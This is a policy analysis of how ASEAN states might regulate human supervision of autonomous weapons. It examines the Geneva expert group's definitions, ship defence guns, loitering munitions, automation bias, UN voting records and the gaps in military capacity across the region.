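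Stop Killer Robots replies that states that value international law should go ahead without the others. Ngô similarly wants to establish a regional norm and hopes outside powers will come to respect it. Neither reply would reassure military planners who expect to fight a stronger navy.

A navy defending itself against Chinese warships needs weapons that hit ships and missiles, so it would lose almost nothing by accepting the narrowest limits, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Requiring a human veto over attacks would be a greater handicap, because jamming can cut the operator's link to the weapon. The drafters might have to relax that requirement for attacks on warships or leave it out of a first agreement.

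A regional agreement makes the most sense for land borders between ASEAN members. Armed drones caused damage in the 2025 fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, according to Liu. Ngô expects machines to misidentify people most often in places like this border, where soldiers, auxiliaries and civilians mix. If both governments ratified a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, it would bind both armies, whatever China or the United States decided.

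## What human supervision of a weapon would require

Supporters of all three approaches want people to supervise weapons, but they differ on what supervision involves. Abdul Rahman hopes for a regional minimum of human oversight but leaves the level open. Brunei's defence institute, which argued for a code, wrote of a human in the loop who approves each engagement. Ngô would give a person a veto. The ICRC wants users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects and, as far as feasible, to be able to switch it off. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while an officer watches would fail the Brunei institute's test but probably pass Ngô's and the ICRC's.

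The ministers' 2025 Joint Statement mentions only measures that "relate to" human judgement and control, so it does not establish what supervision would require. The most detailed text that governments have agreed on is the Geneva expert group's final report, which is not legally binding. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The provisions on human control drafted by the expert group (GGE on LAWS) apply only to weapons that meet the group's definition. Its December 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance, so a navy could not avoid the rules by programming its drone to look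 for a particular hull shape.

The final definition depends on what a system "is capable of". Shortly before the adoption, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, explained that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on each but did not adopt them. A gun with a manual and an automatic setting therefore falls within the definition even if its crew nearly always uses the manual one.

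There appears to be an exception for a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch said this meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the system only a class of targets, such as "warships", and it selects which ones to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon.

### What "control and human judgement" means

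The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. Like the ICRC, it proposed limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon or have it disable itself. Under the draft, a person within a responsible chain of command would also assess the legal obligations, and the weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention.

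By the final session, the United Nations expert group was discussing "control and human judgement" instead of "human judgement and control", and several governments cared about the order. Israel's delegate said that the old wording, as a single concept, invited people to think of continuous control over a weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, plan the mission or activate the weapon. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows that Britain also supported the change, while Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one.

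This stemmed from a disagreement about when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch had already asked governments whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The ICRC's delegate gave a qualified yes, saying that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in each attack. An artillery crew, for example, decides where a shell will land even though it cannot recall the shell after firing.

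Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy, and gave the hypothetical example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. A person probably could not intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore would presumably raise the same objection if ASEAN drafted a rule requiring a human in the loop for every engagement.

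Bangladesh worried that if people may exercise control "indirectly", their involvement could become remote or merely procedural. Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted the listed measures to be obligatory. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration and so were already a bare minimum. Canada replied that the measures should depend on the circumstances and that states would not have to apply all of them. On Canada's reading, a navy could limit where a drone flies but not for how long, and still comply.

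The final report of the UN talks affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The group removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, along with the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability".

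Those four words were missing from the December draft, and in January Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for their return. They were back in the July draft as requirements, and the ICRC (2026) linked them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. They were removed again in September. The chair told governments afterwards that users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. An engineer can measure how reliably a drone recognises a patrol boat, but it is harder to test a ministry's claim that its officers understand the drone.

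Human Rights Watch had also asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The December draft contained only a requirement to ensure such control. If a navy bought a weapon that could not be deactivated, a ban would make the weapon itself unlawful, but the requirement would let the navy argue that planning and area limits provided enough control.

### A ship's close-in gun

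A close-in weapon system is a warship's last defence against missiles. It tracks approaching objects and can fire faster than a person could aim. If it can do this without an operator, it is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition, although navies have used such guns for decades and few people would think of them when they hear the term "killer robot".

The proposed control measures suit the gun fairly well. It has a short range and attacks objects that are heading for the ship. Its crew is on board and can switch it off. An officer can keep it on manual near a busy port and select the automatic setting only when expecting an attack. Before the adoption of the text, Turkey stated its understanding that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, including for self-protection.

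Cheap drones make the gun harder to supervise. A crew expecting only missiles could set it to ignore anything slow, which would protect helicopters and light aircraft. To stop a drone flying at 40 metres per second, the crew would have to lower the gun's minimum target speed, and some aircraft with people on board fly at about the same speed as the drone. An operator would then have to watch the automatic setting more closely, and drones may attack in greater numbers than missiles.

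Mei Ching Liu's RSIS commentary states that "there are no such air defence systems in Southeast Asia", referring to systems that protect military bases from missiles, rockets and mortars, as Israel's Iron Dome does. The region may still have autonomous air defences on ships. Liu acknowledged that Vietnam's ship-mounted Palma guns could meet the definition.

Liu's remark needs rechecking even for land-based systems, because it dates from late 2025, before the group settled on a definition based on capability. Under that definition, a land-based battery with an automatic setting counts even if its crew never uses the setting. Confirming that Southeast Asia has no such batteries would require examining the operating modes of every battery in the region, not just looking for a system like Iron Dome.

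### A loitering munition

The same type of loitering munition can be closely supervised on one mission and barely supervised on the next. An operator might watch its video, choose a vehicle and confirm the strike, or might send it to search a stretch of coast and attack any radar it finds. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of these drones may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. It argues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" fail to describe how such a weapon behaves.

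The capability test deals with part of this problem. Under this test, a munition that can choose its own target is an autonomous weapon even while an operator is choosing for it, but a munition is not autonomous if it physically cannot attack without an operator's command.

The exception for specific groups is more troublesome. Suppose an officer identifies three enemy patrol boats and launches a munition that will choose which of them to hit. The officer's government could say that the boats were a specific group, so the weapon fell outside the definition. Critics could reply that the same munition can hunt for any patrol boat, and In den Bosch insisted that a weapon's capability determines whether the definition covers it. The exception's wording gives the government some support, but the critics have the better argument, because otherwise the same munition could be covered under one order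 and not under the next.

A manufacturer could program the munition to ask for approval while it has a radio link and to attack by itself if the link fails. An enemy could then remove the need for human approval by jamming the link. The December draft would bar the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, but a government might answer that an officer had authorised the change before launch. To prevent this, a rule could require the munition to abandon the attack when it loses contact, or allow it to continue only against a target that a person had already approved.

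### Software that recommends targets

A program that ranks suspicious ships for a naval officer is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets. If a missile battery automatically fired at the top-ranked ship, the program and the battery together would be an autonomous weapon. If an officer has to press a button before the battery fires, the combination falls outside the definition, no matter how little the officer knows about the target.

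Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a different test for which systems need extra oversight. A system qualifies if it relies on modern AI methods that carry particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings, and also contributes to decisions on lethal force with some autonomy. This includes systems that only give advice and are overseen by a human.

Their test reverses some of the Geneva results, since it includes the ranking software but would leave out an older ship's gun that follows simple programmed rules. That makes sense for researchers concerned with AI, but an older gun can also hit the wrong aircraft. A regional rule on human supervision would need to cover both the gun and the software, with separate requirements for each. The gun's crew must be able to stop it, and the officer using the software needs enough time and evidence to disagree with its rankings.

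### Twelve drones in 100 seconds

In a hypothetical example, a frigate detects twelve attack drones 4 km away, all flying towards it at 40 metres per second, so they will arrive in 100 seconds (4,000 ÷ 40). An operator needs 15 seconds to examine each drone on the screen and approve a shot. One operator can therefore check and approve shots at six drones, and would finish checking the seventh five seconds after it hit the ship. Two operators who divide the targets equally can check and approve shots at all twelve in time.

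This is generous to the crew. The sixth approval comes after 90 seconds, when the drones are only 400 metres away, and the gun still has to hit them. If the last approval must come while the drones are at least 1 km away, the operators have only 75 seconds. Detecting the drones earlier helps a great deal, while faster attackers can make individual approval impossible:

| Situation | Time for approvals | Cleared by one operator | Cleared by two |
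|---|---|---|---|
| Drones detected at 4 km | 100 seconds | 6 | 12 |
| Same, with the last approval at 1 km | 75 seconds | 5 | 10 |
| Drones detected at 8 km | 200 seconds | 13 | 26 |
| Missile at 300 metres per second, detected at 4 km | 13 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Human supervision therefore depends partly on equipment. A navy with better radar can keep a person in the loop during an attack that would force a poorer navy to use the gun's automatic setting. The missile in the last row also supports Singapore's point about air defence, because it would hit the ship before an operator could finish one check.

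Suppose twenty drones appear at 4 km and the frigate's two operators can clear at most twelve. The captain has three options.

The operators could approve targets in groups. Two operators would need 45 seconds to approve five groups of four, leaving time to shoot, but they would no longer check each target individually. A neighbouring country's rescue drone or a small aircraft that strayed into a group could look much like the rest on radar, and a single approval would authorise shooting it down with them.

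The captain could authorise the gun in advance to fire at any drone that comes within, say, 3 km of the ship during the next ten minutes. After that order, no person judges what enters the area, so the captain has to know beforehand who is likely to be there. That may be easy in open ocean, but it is much harder off a fishing port where people also fly drones.

Finally, the gun could fire at everything it classified as hostile unless someone stopped it. No one would then have to approve an attack, so a distracted or confused operator would in effect be consenting to it. If the gun moved to a new target every three seconds, it would attack five targets before an operator finished one 15-second check. A veto that slow is useful for stopping a gun that is obviously malfunctioning, but not for correcting individual mistakes.

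For a ship under attack far from civilian traffic, authorising the gun to fire within a small area for a short time seems the best of these options. The captain has time to make a real decision, and an operator can still stop the gun. Near civilians, group approval would be safer, because someone at least looks at what is there. In either case, a sensible captain would break a rule that demanded individual approval without exception.

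### Why a person's presence may not be enough

Each calculation above assumes that 15 seconds of human attention produces an independent judgement. The operator may instead accept the machine's advice without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a human or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and compared the results with what participants knew about AI.

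People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

The experiment surveyed members of the public, not trained gun crews, so it cannot show how often naval operators would approve a bad recommendation. But the pattern suggests that a ministry could give its operators a two-day introduction to AI, report that it had safeguards in place, and leave them trusting AI more than before. The December draft in Geneva called on governments to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but did not suggest how to measure it.

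Fatigue makes supervision harder. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how drone pilots suffer from exhaustion, emotional distress and mental overload, even though they work far from the fighting. Their reactions slow and they make more mistakes. An operator who needs 15 seconds for a proper check at the start of a watch may need 20 by the end, or may still take 15 but check less carefully.

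A careful operator can still lack the information to catch an error. If the screen shows a red symbol marked "hostile drone, 94%", the operator knows how the software classified the object but has no separate evidence to check that against. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe, which may perform worse in the tropics. Its confidence figure could be as high off Borneo as in the Baltic even if it was less reliable off Borneo, and the operator would have no way to tell. A camera image or a second sensor would help the operator more than another confidence figure.

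The operator also needs the authority to refuse. A captain might tell a junior sailor that no drone must get through. If the sailor rejects a recommendation to fire and the drone hits the ship, the sailor will be blamed, but a sailor who approves and shoots down a light aircraft can say that the system had classified it as hostile. With incentives like these, most people would approve. Zampaglione and colleagues use the term "moral buffer" for the way an autonomous weapon can weaken people's sense of responsibility for what it does. Commanders would have to state in advance that an operator may withhold approval, and not punish anyone who does so in good faith.

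### Singapore on AI agents

Joseph Leong of Singapore's defence ministry told the Digital Defence Symposium in July 2026 that technology was moving from being just a tool to "an actor in its own right". He meant especially AI agents, programs that evaluate a situation, make a decision and carry it out. Most of his examples came from cyber defence, but he added that military agents could access sensitive data and perform consequential actions, "including lethal tasks".

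Leong explicitly ruled out a machine sharing the blame, though the word "actor" might suggest that it could. He asked how to design for accountability as armed forces automate more of their work.

Agents make supervision harder because they can divide a decision into many steps. One might choose which radar tracks to examine, a second might match them to a list of threats, and a third might assign each threat to a gun. The operator who approves the last step has not seen which tracks the first agent left out, so that approval would do little to correct an earlier error. Zampaglione and colleagues warn that complex battle-management systems can behave in ways nobody programmed, leading to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

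Leong warned in a speech that losing control in the military domain risked chaos. Six weeks later, Singapore's delegate in Geneva said that nobody could control every moment of an air-defence engagement. Both statements can be true if people exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding what a system may do, where and for how long. In that case, the officer who sets those limits needs as much scrutiny as the operator at the screen.

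### What a checkable rule could contain

Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security* proposes turning the 2025 Joint Statement into a practical annex under the ADMM-Plus, covering encounters at sea and in the air. Its author, Apoorba Banerjee, is a strategist at an industrial company in Malaysia. The annex would define human control over AI that helps choose targets, release weapons or manage escalation. It would also set a minimum level of human involvement in releasing a weapon, require event logs specific to each AI model and establish hotlines between countries for AI incidents.

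Banerjee does not define the minimum, and the proposal has no power to abort an attack, no limits on area or time, and no training requirement. With those additions, an annex could contain five elements that an outsider might check:

- An approval standard. One person approves each target after seeing evidence from at least two sensors, and no operator has more targets than the time allows. A commander may move to group approval or automatic fire only when attackers outnumber what the operators can clear, and must record the reason.
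- Limits of area and time. The commander sets a radius and a period for automatic fire, for example 3 km and ten minutes. When the period ends, the gun returns to manual unless the commander renews the order.
- Power to abort. A named person on watch can stop the weapon without asking a superior, and it must cease firing within a stated number of seconds. A munition that may lose radio contact must be able to disable itself.
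- Event logs. The system records what it detected and recommended, which software version was running, what the operator saw, and when the operator approved or refused. A list of approvals alone would show that someone was present, but not whether that person had any grounds for the decision.
- Training. Operators must catch a set proportion of planted errors in a simulator, at the end of a long watch as well as the beginning. Hours in a classroom would not count towards the pass mark.

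The log would make the other elements easier to check. If an operator approved twelve targets in 24 seconds, investigators would know that the operator had not spent 15 seconds on each. They could also see whether the commander had switched to automatic fire before the attack became too large to handle by hand. A neighbouring state whose aircraft had come under fire could ask for those records through the hotline, instead of asking in general whether the navy had exercised human control.

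Banerjee suggests testing the annex in existing exercises and publishing the results in aggregate. The twelve-drone attack would make a good scenario, with a rescue drone hidden among the attackers. The organisers would not have to write everything themselves, because UNIDIR ran four workshops during the final Geneva session based on realistic combat scenarios with legal questions. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists them among the side events. Publishing only aggregate figures would encourage navies to take part by sparing them individual embarrassment, but Malaysia could not learn from those figures whether Indonesia's operators had spotted the rescue drone, or the reverse. The participants could exchange their own results privately.

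The ADMM-Plus may be too large a group for a first attempt. Its members include Russia. A week after the Geneva report's adoption, Russia's delegate said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. ASEAN's members could first hold an exercise of their own, agree on how many seconds an approval should take, and then offer the annex to their partners.

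## How far the member states already agree in global forums

Any ASEAN rule on supervising weapons would need the consent of eleven governments, and their conduct in larger forums gives some idea of what they would accept. All of them can vote on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, and some also take part in the Geneva talks or endorse voluntary declarations. Voting for a resolution takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence than joining a weapons treaty, which usually requires passing a law at home.

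### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament, approved a fourth in October 2026.

No ASEAN government opposed or abstained on the 2023 and 2024 UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In the committee's 2023 vote, the United Nations recorded 164 states in favour and five against: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists three governments that voted against the 2024 resolution and fifteen that abstained, none of them Southeast Asian. The 2026 vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. These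 results do not prove that all eleven ASEAN members voted yes every time, because a delegation can also miss a vote, as sixteen of the UN's 193 members did in 2026.

Over the four years, the resolutions' supporters asked for more. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. In 2025 they called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". By 2026 they were asking the parties to "advance to negotiations". None of these requests required a legally binding result. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and expressed regret that it did not reflect most governments' wish to start treaty negotiations.

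A yes vote on such a text commits a government to very little, since it does not have to give up a weapon or change how its forces use one. Most ASEAN members also do not belong to the Convention, so by voting yes they are asking other governments to negotiate.

Two votes on 6 November 2025 show how support can shrink when a resolution is more specific. The First Committee approved a general resolution on AI in the military domain by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. A resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That was 51 fewer votes in favour. The comparison may exaggerate the problem for ASEAN, because nuclear-armed states and their allies have particular reasons to resist rules on nuclear command.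 Still, the drop is a good reason not to treat votes for a general resolution as support for a specific limit on weapons.

The votes are more useful for comparing ASEAN with its eight partners in the ADMM-Plus. Russia voted against the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the United States voted against the one in 2026. India voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. China also abstained that year. Four of the eight partners have declined to support at least one of these fairly mild texts. A rule on human supervision would probably have a better chance if ASEAN's members negotiated it among themselves first.

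### The foreign ministers' communiqué

ASEAN's foreign ministers went further than the General Assembly in July 2025. In the joint communiqué of their Kuala Lumpur meeting (ASEAN, 2025), they expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups. They also stressed the importance of "continued inclusive dialogue" towards a "robust, future-proof, and legally-binding instrument".

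ASEAN's expression of concern follows the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution almost word for word, but the drafters left out humanitarian crises, miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. The foreign ministries seem to have used language their delegations already knew instead of working out a regional view of the risks.

The words "legally-binding" in the communiqué matter more, because all ten members at the time accepted them, including those that have said little elsewhere about autonomous weapons. If one of the ten now rejected binding law in principle, its neighbours could ask why it had agreed to the communiqué. Timor-Leste, then still an observer, took no part in the decision.

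The ministers nevertheless supported dialogue towards an instrument, not negotiations on one, and they named no forum or deadline. They also did not mention a prohibition or describe any form of human control. Their communiqué is therefore compatible with a legally binding treaty that requires only national weapons reviews, or with one that bans every weapon able to attack people by itself. It concerns global as well as regional stability, so it does not show that the ministers wanted a separate treaty for Southeast Asia.

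ASEAN's foreign and defence ministries appear to approach military AI differently. The foreign ministers listed autonomous weapons after nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and an arms race in outer space, treating them as an arms control problem. Five months earlier, the defence ministers had grouped AI with disasters, terrorism and cyber attacks, and had not mentioned autonomous weapons. Diplomats can agree to seek a treaty without deciding which weapons their own armed forces would have to restrict. The defence ministries would have to make that decision, and they have not publicly joined the call for binding law.

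Elsewhere in the communiqué, the foreign ministers noted that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification mechanism continues to challenge its effectiveness. They did not apply this point to autonomous weapons, though a software change can be even harder to detect than a hidden laboratory. If they want a robust instrument, they will need to decide how much verification of their own forces they would accept.

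### Where individual governments stand

The members differ more in what they have done individually. Mei Ching Liu's RSIS commentary gives their status in the Convention as of December 2025 and describes several national positions. Stop Killer Robots' list of co-sponsors also helps a little in telling the members apart, because a co-sponsor puts its name to a resolution before the vote.

| Member | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Co-sponsored the 2025 UN resolution | Joined the July 2025 communiqué | National position described by Liu |
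|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Not a party | No | Yes | None |
| Cambodia | Party | No | Yes | None |
| Indonesia | Not a party | No | Yes | None |
| Laos | Party | No | Yes | None |
| Malaysia | Not a party | No | Yes | None |
| Myanmar | Not a party | No | Yes | None |
| Philippines | Party | Yes | Yes | Supports a binding instrument |
| Singapore | Party since 2023 | No | Yes | Supported considering next steps, without calling for negotiations |
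| Thailand | Observer at the talks | No | Yes | Called for negotiations |
| Timor-Leste | Not a party | No | Not yet a member | None |
| Vietnam | Signed but not ratified | No | Yes | None |

The entries marked "none" mean that any claim that ASEAN agrees depends heavily on the communiqué, whose wording nearly all the governments with those entries accepted. The entries do not show opposition to a treaty.

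The Philippines has the longest record of support for a treaty. It has taken part in the Geneva expert group since it began and has served as a "Friend of the Chair", whose role is to consult other governments and help the chair find consensus. It also hosted the regional conference of December 2023, which the ICRC described as a valuable chance to hear from Indo-Pacific states. Co-sponsoring a resolution or hosting a conference is much easier than giving up a weapon, but the Philippines has kept up this work for years, so its support is probably more than a courtesy.

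Even so, the Philippines did not join a statement that Brazil delivered in Geneva in September 2025 on behalf of 42 states. Those states considered the expert group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Liu suggests that the Philippines may have disliked the language or its diplomats may not have had time to consult Manila. A change of policy seems unlikely, since the Philippines co-sponsored the UN resolution two months later, and a single missing signature, like a single yes vote, is weak evidence of a state's position.

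Thailand joined Brazil's statement but hardly spoke during the session. Liu links this support to Thailand's border conflict with Cambodia. Cambodia is a party to the Convention, but Thailand is not. A new protocol would cover both armies on that border only if Thailand joined the Convention and both governments accepted the protocol. If Thailand announced that it was preparing to join, that would be better evidence of its commitment than another statement in Geneva.

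Singapore is the opposite case. It accepted legal limits on some existing weapons when it joined the Convention in 2023, a step that Liu says typically requires legislation. In September 2025, however, it supported a statement with Australia, Britain, Canada and others that discussed next steps without calling for negotiations. Its diplomats have been active in the talks, and Austria, one of the main supporters of a treaty, praised their practical examples. But Singapore has not said that this subject is ready for a treaty, and its objections to constant human control of air defences suggest that it would want any treaty to suit its own systems.

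Singapore has done the most recent legal work, the Philippines has campaigned longest, and Thailand made the clearest call to negotiate that September, so the three governments are hard to rank by commitment. None has publicly renounced a type of autonomous weapon. Doing so would be by far the strongest evidence of commitment, because the government would give up a military option whether or not its neighbours did the same.

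### REAIM and the Political Declaration

Governments that prefer guidance to a treaty can also work through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse. Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit.

The United States used the first summit to launch a separate text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states, including Singapore, had endorsed it by May 2026. Phar Kim Beng, a professor of ASEAN studies in Malaysia, wrote in the Malay Mail that its main subjects are accountability, human oversight, reliability, testing, transparency and safeguards against unintended escalation. He acknowledged that it is not binding and has weak enforcement, but argued that even imperfect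 norms can change what governments do over time.

Endorsing the Political Declaration is in one respect better evidence of agreement than a yes vote on the UN's autonomous weapons resolutions, because the government is making a declaration about its own forces. A journalist or member of parliament can then ask how those forces test their systems, whereas a yes vote gives them much less to ask about. But a government can also endorse the declaration to stay close to Washington and then do very little.

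For the same reason, a missing endorsement proves little about a government's view of AI. Indonesia could accept every practical measure in the declaration and still not want to sign up to an American initiative. Phar wants ASEAN to develop its own principles through the ADMM-Plus and other regional meetings that include the major powers. These principles could attract governments that agree with the declaration's substance but dislike its sponsor. To add to the defence ministers' 2025 Joint Statement, which already covers responsibility in general terms, they would need something like the declaration's provisions on testing and oversight.

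Endorsing these documents also does not show whether a government supports a treaty. Some governments see voluntary measures as a first step toward a treaty, and others see them as an alternative to one. The United States has promoted voluntary norms while voting against the 2026 resolution on negotiations. A Southeast Asian government could endorse the same declaration and still support a treaty, but it would need to state that support explicitly.

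### The Geneva talks in 2026

The expert group on autonomous weapons met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its task, under the agenda published by the United Nations (2026), was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as governments that did not. It also postponed their main disagreement until the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, when the parties could decide what to do with the result.

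Early in October, seven countries that support a treaty proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold expected fierce resistance to it from the United States and Russia, which preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

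Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a procedural dispute over observers' rights also disrupted the start of the conference.

The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties instructed the expert group to "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons.

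The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and the new task is firmer than formulating elements. But the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of these governments have only not ruled out a treaty, so all 98 would not necessarily sign one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at the conference. No ASEAN member was in this group, although the Philippines shares its aim.

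The compromise lets ASEAN's members, including both Singapore and the Philippines, help to draft an instrument without first agreeing on its legal form. By the end of 2028, though, a government that has supported only "dialogue" will have to take a position on a particular text. The foreign ministers could prepare by agreeing on which provisions they want to be binding, starting with those their defence ministries already accept.

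### What Southeast Asia loses by staying away

Liu argues that governments outside the talks let others, including countries that manufacture the weapons, write rules that could cover systems ASEAN members already own.

This argument is persuasive as far as the text is concerned. Much of the work in Geneva is on individual phrases, and a navy that escorts tankers through the Malacca Strait has different problems from one that patrols the North Atlantic. Malaysia, for example, could explain how hard it is to keep an automatic weapon away from civilians where small fishing boats are almost always present, which other delegations may not think of. The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so Laos formally has the same power as Russia to hold up a text.

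To gain this influence, a government must join the Convention and participate actively. Cambodia and Laos are parties, but Liu identifies the Philippines and Singapore as the most active Southeast Asian participants. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat in Geneva covering disarmament and several other subjects, who cannot argue about target selection without help from military lawyers and engineers at home. If Indonesia joined the Convention without sending such specialists, it would gain little beyond a vote.

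The argument is weaker on whether there will be a treaty at all. The Philippines and dozens of other supporters could not overcome American and Russian opposition in November. Six or seven more Southeast Asian parties would have enlarged the majority, but the consensus rule would still have let a single government block agreement. The Convention's parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

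Governments could also move the negotiations elsewhere, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the Convention. If supporters took a treaty to the General Assembly, all eleven ASEAN members could vote on it without first joining the Convention. Joining therefore makes more sense for a government that cares about the wording due by 2028 than for one that mainly wants a ban as soon as possible.

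A protocol would not bind a government that stays outside it, but it could still affect the weapons that government imports. Suppose a European manufacturer has to add a self-destruct device and an operator's off switch because its own government has joined the protocol. It might sell the same model to Malaysia, which had no part in discussing those changes. They could well be improvements, but Malaysia might have asked for different ones, such as better recognition of small wooden boats.

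Member states could gain some of this influence much more easily. Thailand joined the September 2025 statement as an observer, so other non-parties could do the same. The foreign ministers could also agree on a short set of comments on the draft each year and ask the Philippines or Singapore to present them for all eleven members. The comments would need defence ministries' approval, which would force diplomats and armed forces to settle their positions together. If the eleven could agree only to repeat the July 2025 communiqué, that would show they share little beyond the wish to keep talking. A joint comment on how an operator should supervise a ship's gun would be much better evidence of agreement than another unanimous vote in New York.

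## Whether unequal capacity must be reduced before rules are agreed

To write a joint comment on supervising a ship's gun, ASEAN would need engineers, military lawyers and people who have operated such guns. Singapore could find them all in its defence establishment, but Timor-Leste almost certainly could not. This capacity gap, which the defence ministers promised in 2025 to reduce "progressively", may be a reason to build up the weaker ministries before asking them to accept rules. But waiting would give every member time to buy weapons that it would later be unwilling to limit.

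### The size of the gap

Military spending is the easiest part of capacity to compare. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks it, put Southeast Asia's total for 2025, excluding Laos, at $67.1 billion, up 15 per cent from the year before after inflation. Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam spent $42.9 billion of that, nearly two-thirds. No other ASEAN member was among the world's forty biggest spenders, so each of the rest spent at most $6.4 billion, the amount spent by fortieth-placed Iraq.

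The closest measure of skills and institutions is the consultancy Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, which ranks 195 governments. The ranks below come from the corrected edition, because the one published in December 2025 contained wrong scores.

| Member | Military spending, 2025 | AI readiness rank | Defence AI policy or related unit | Examples of relevant equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
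| Singapore | $17.4 billion | 7 | Principles since 2021, AI centre since 2024 | Decision-support system, Heron 1 and Hermes 450 drones |
| Thailand | At most $6.4 billion | 34 | – | Hermes 900 drones |
| Malaysia | At most $6.4 billion | 38 | Cyber and electromagnetic division, no single AI strategy | Anka drones ordered from Turkey, prototype ground vehicle |
| Philippines | At most $6.4 billion | 43 | Armed forces cyber command | Hermes 450 and 900 drones |
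| Vietnam | $10.5 billion | 45 | – | Palma ship guns |
| Indonesia | $15.0 billion | 46 | – | CH-4 drones, Anka drones ordered from Turkey |
| Brunei | At most $6.4 billion | 97 | – | Integrator drones |
| Cambodia | At most $6.4 billion | 118 | – | – |
| Laos | No figure | 125 | – | – |
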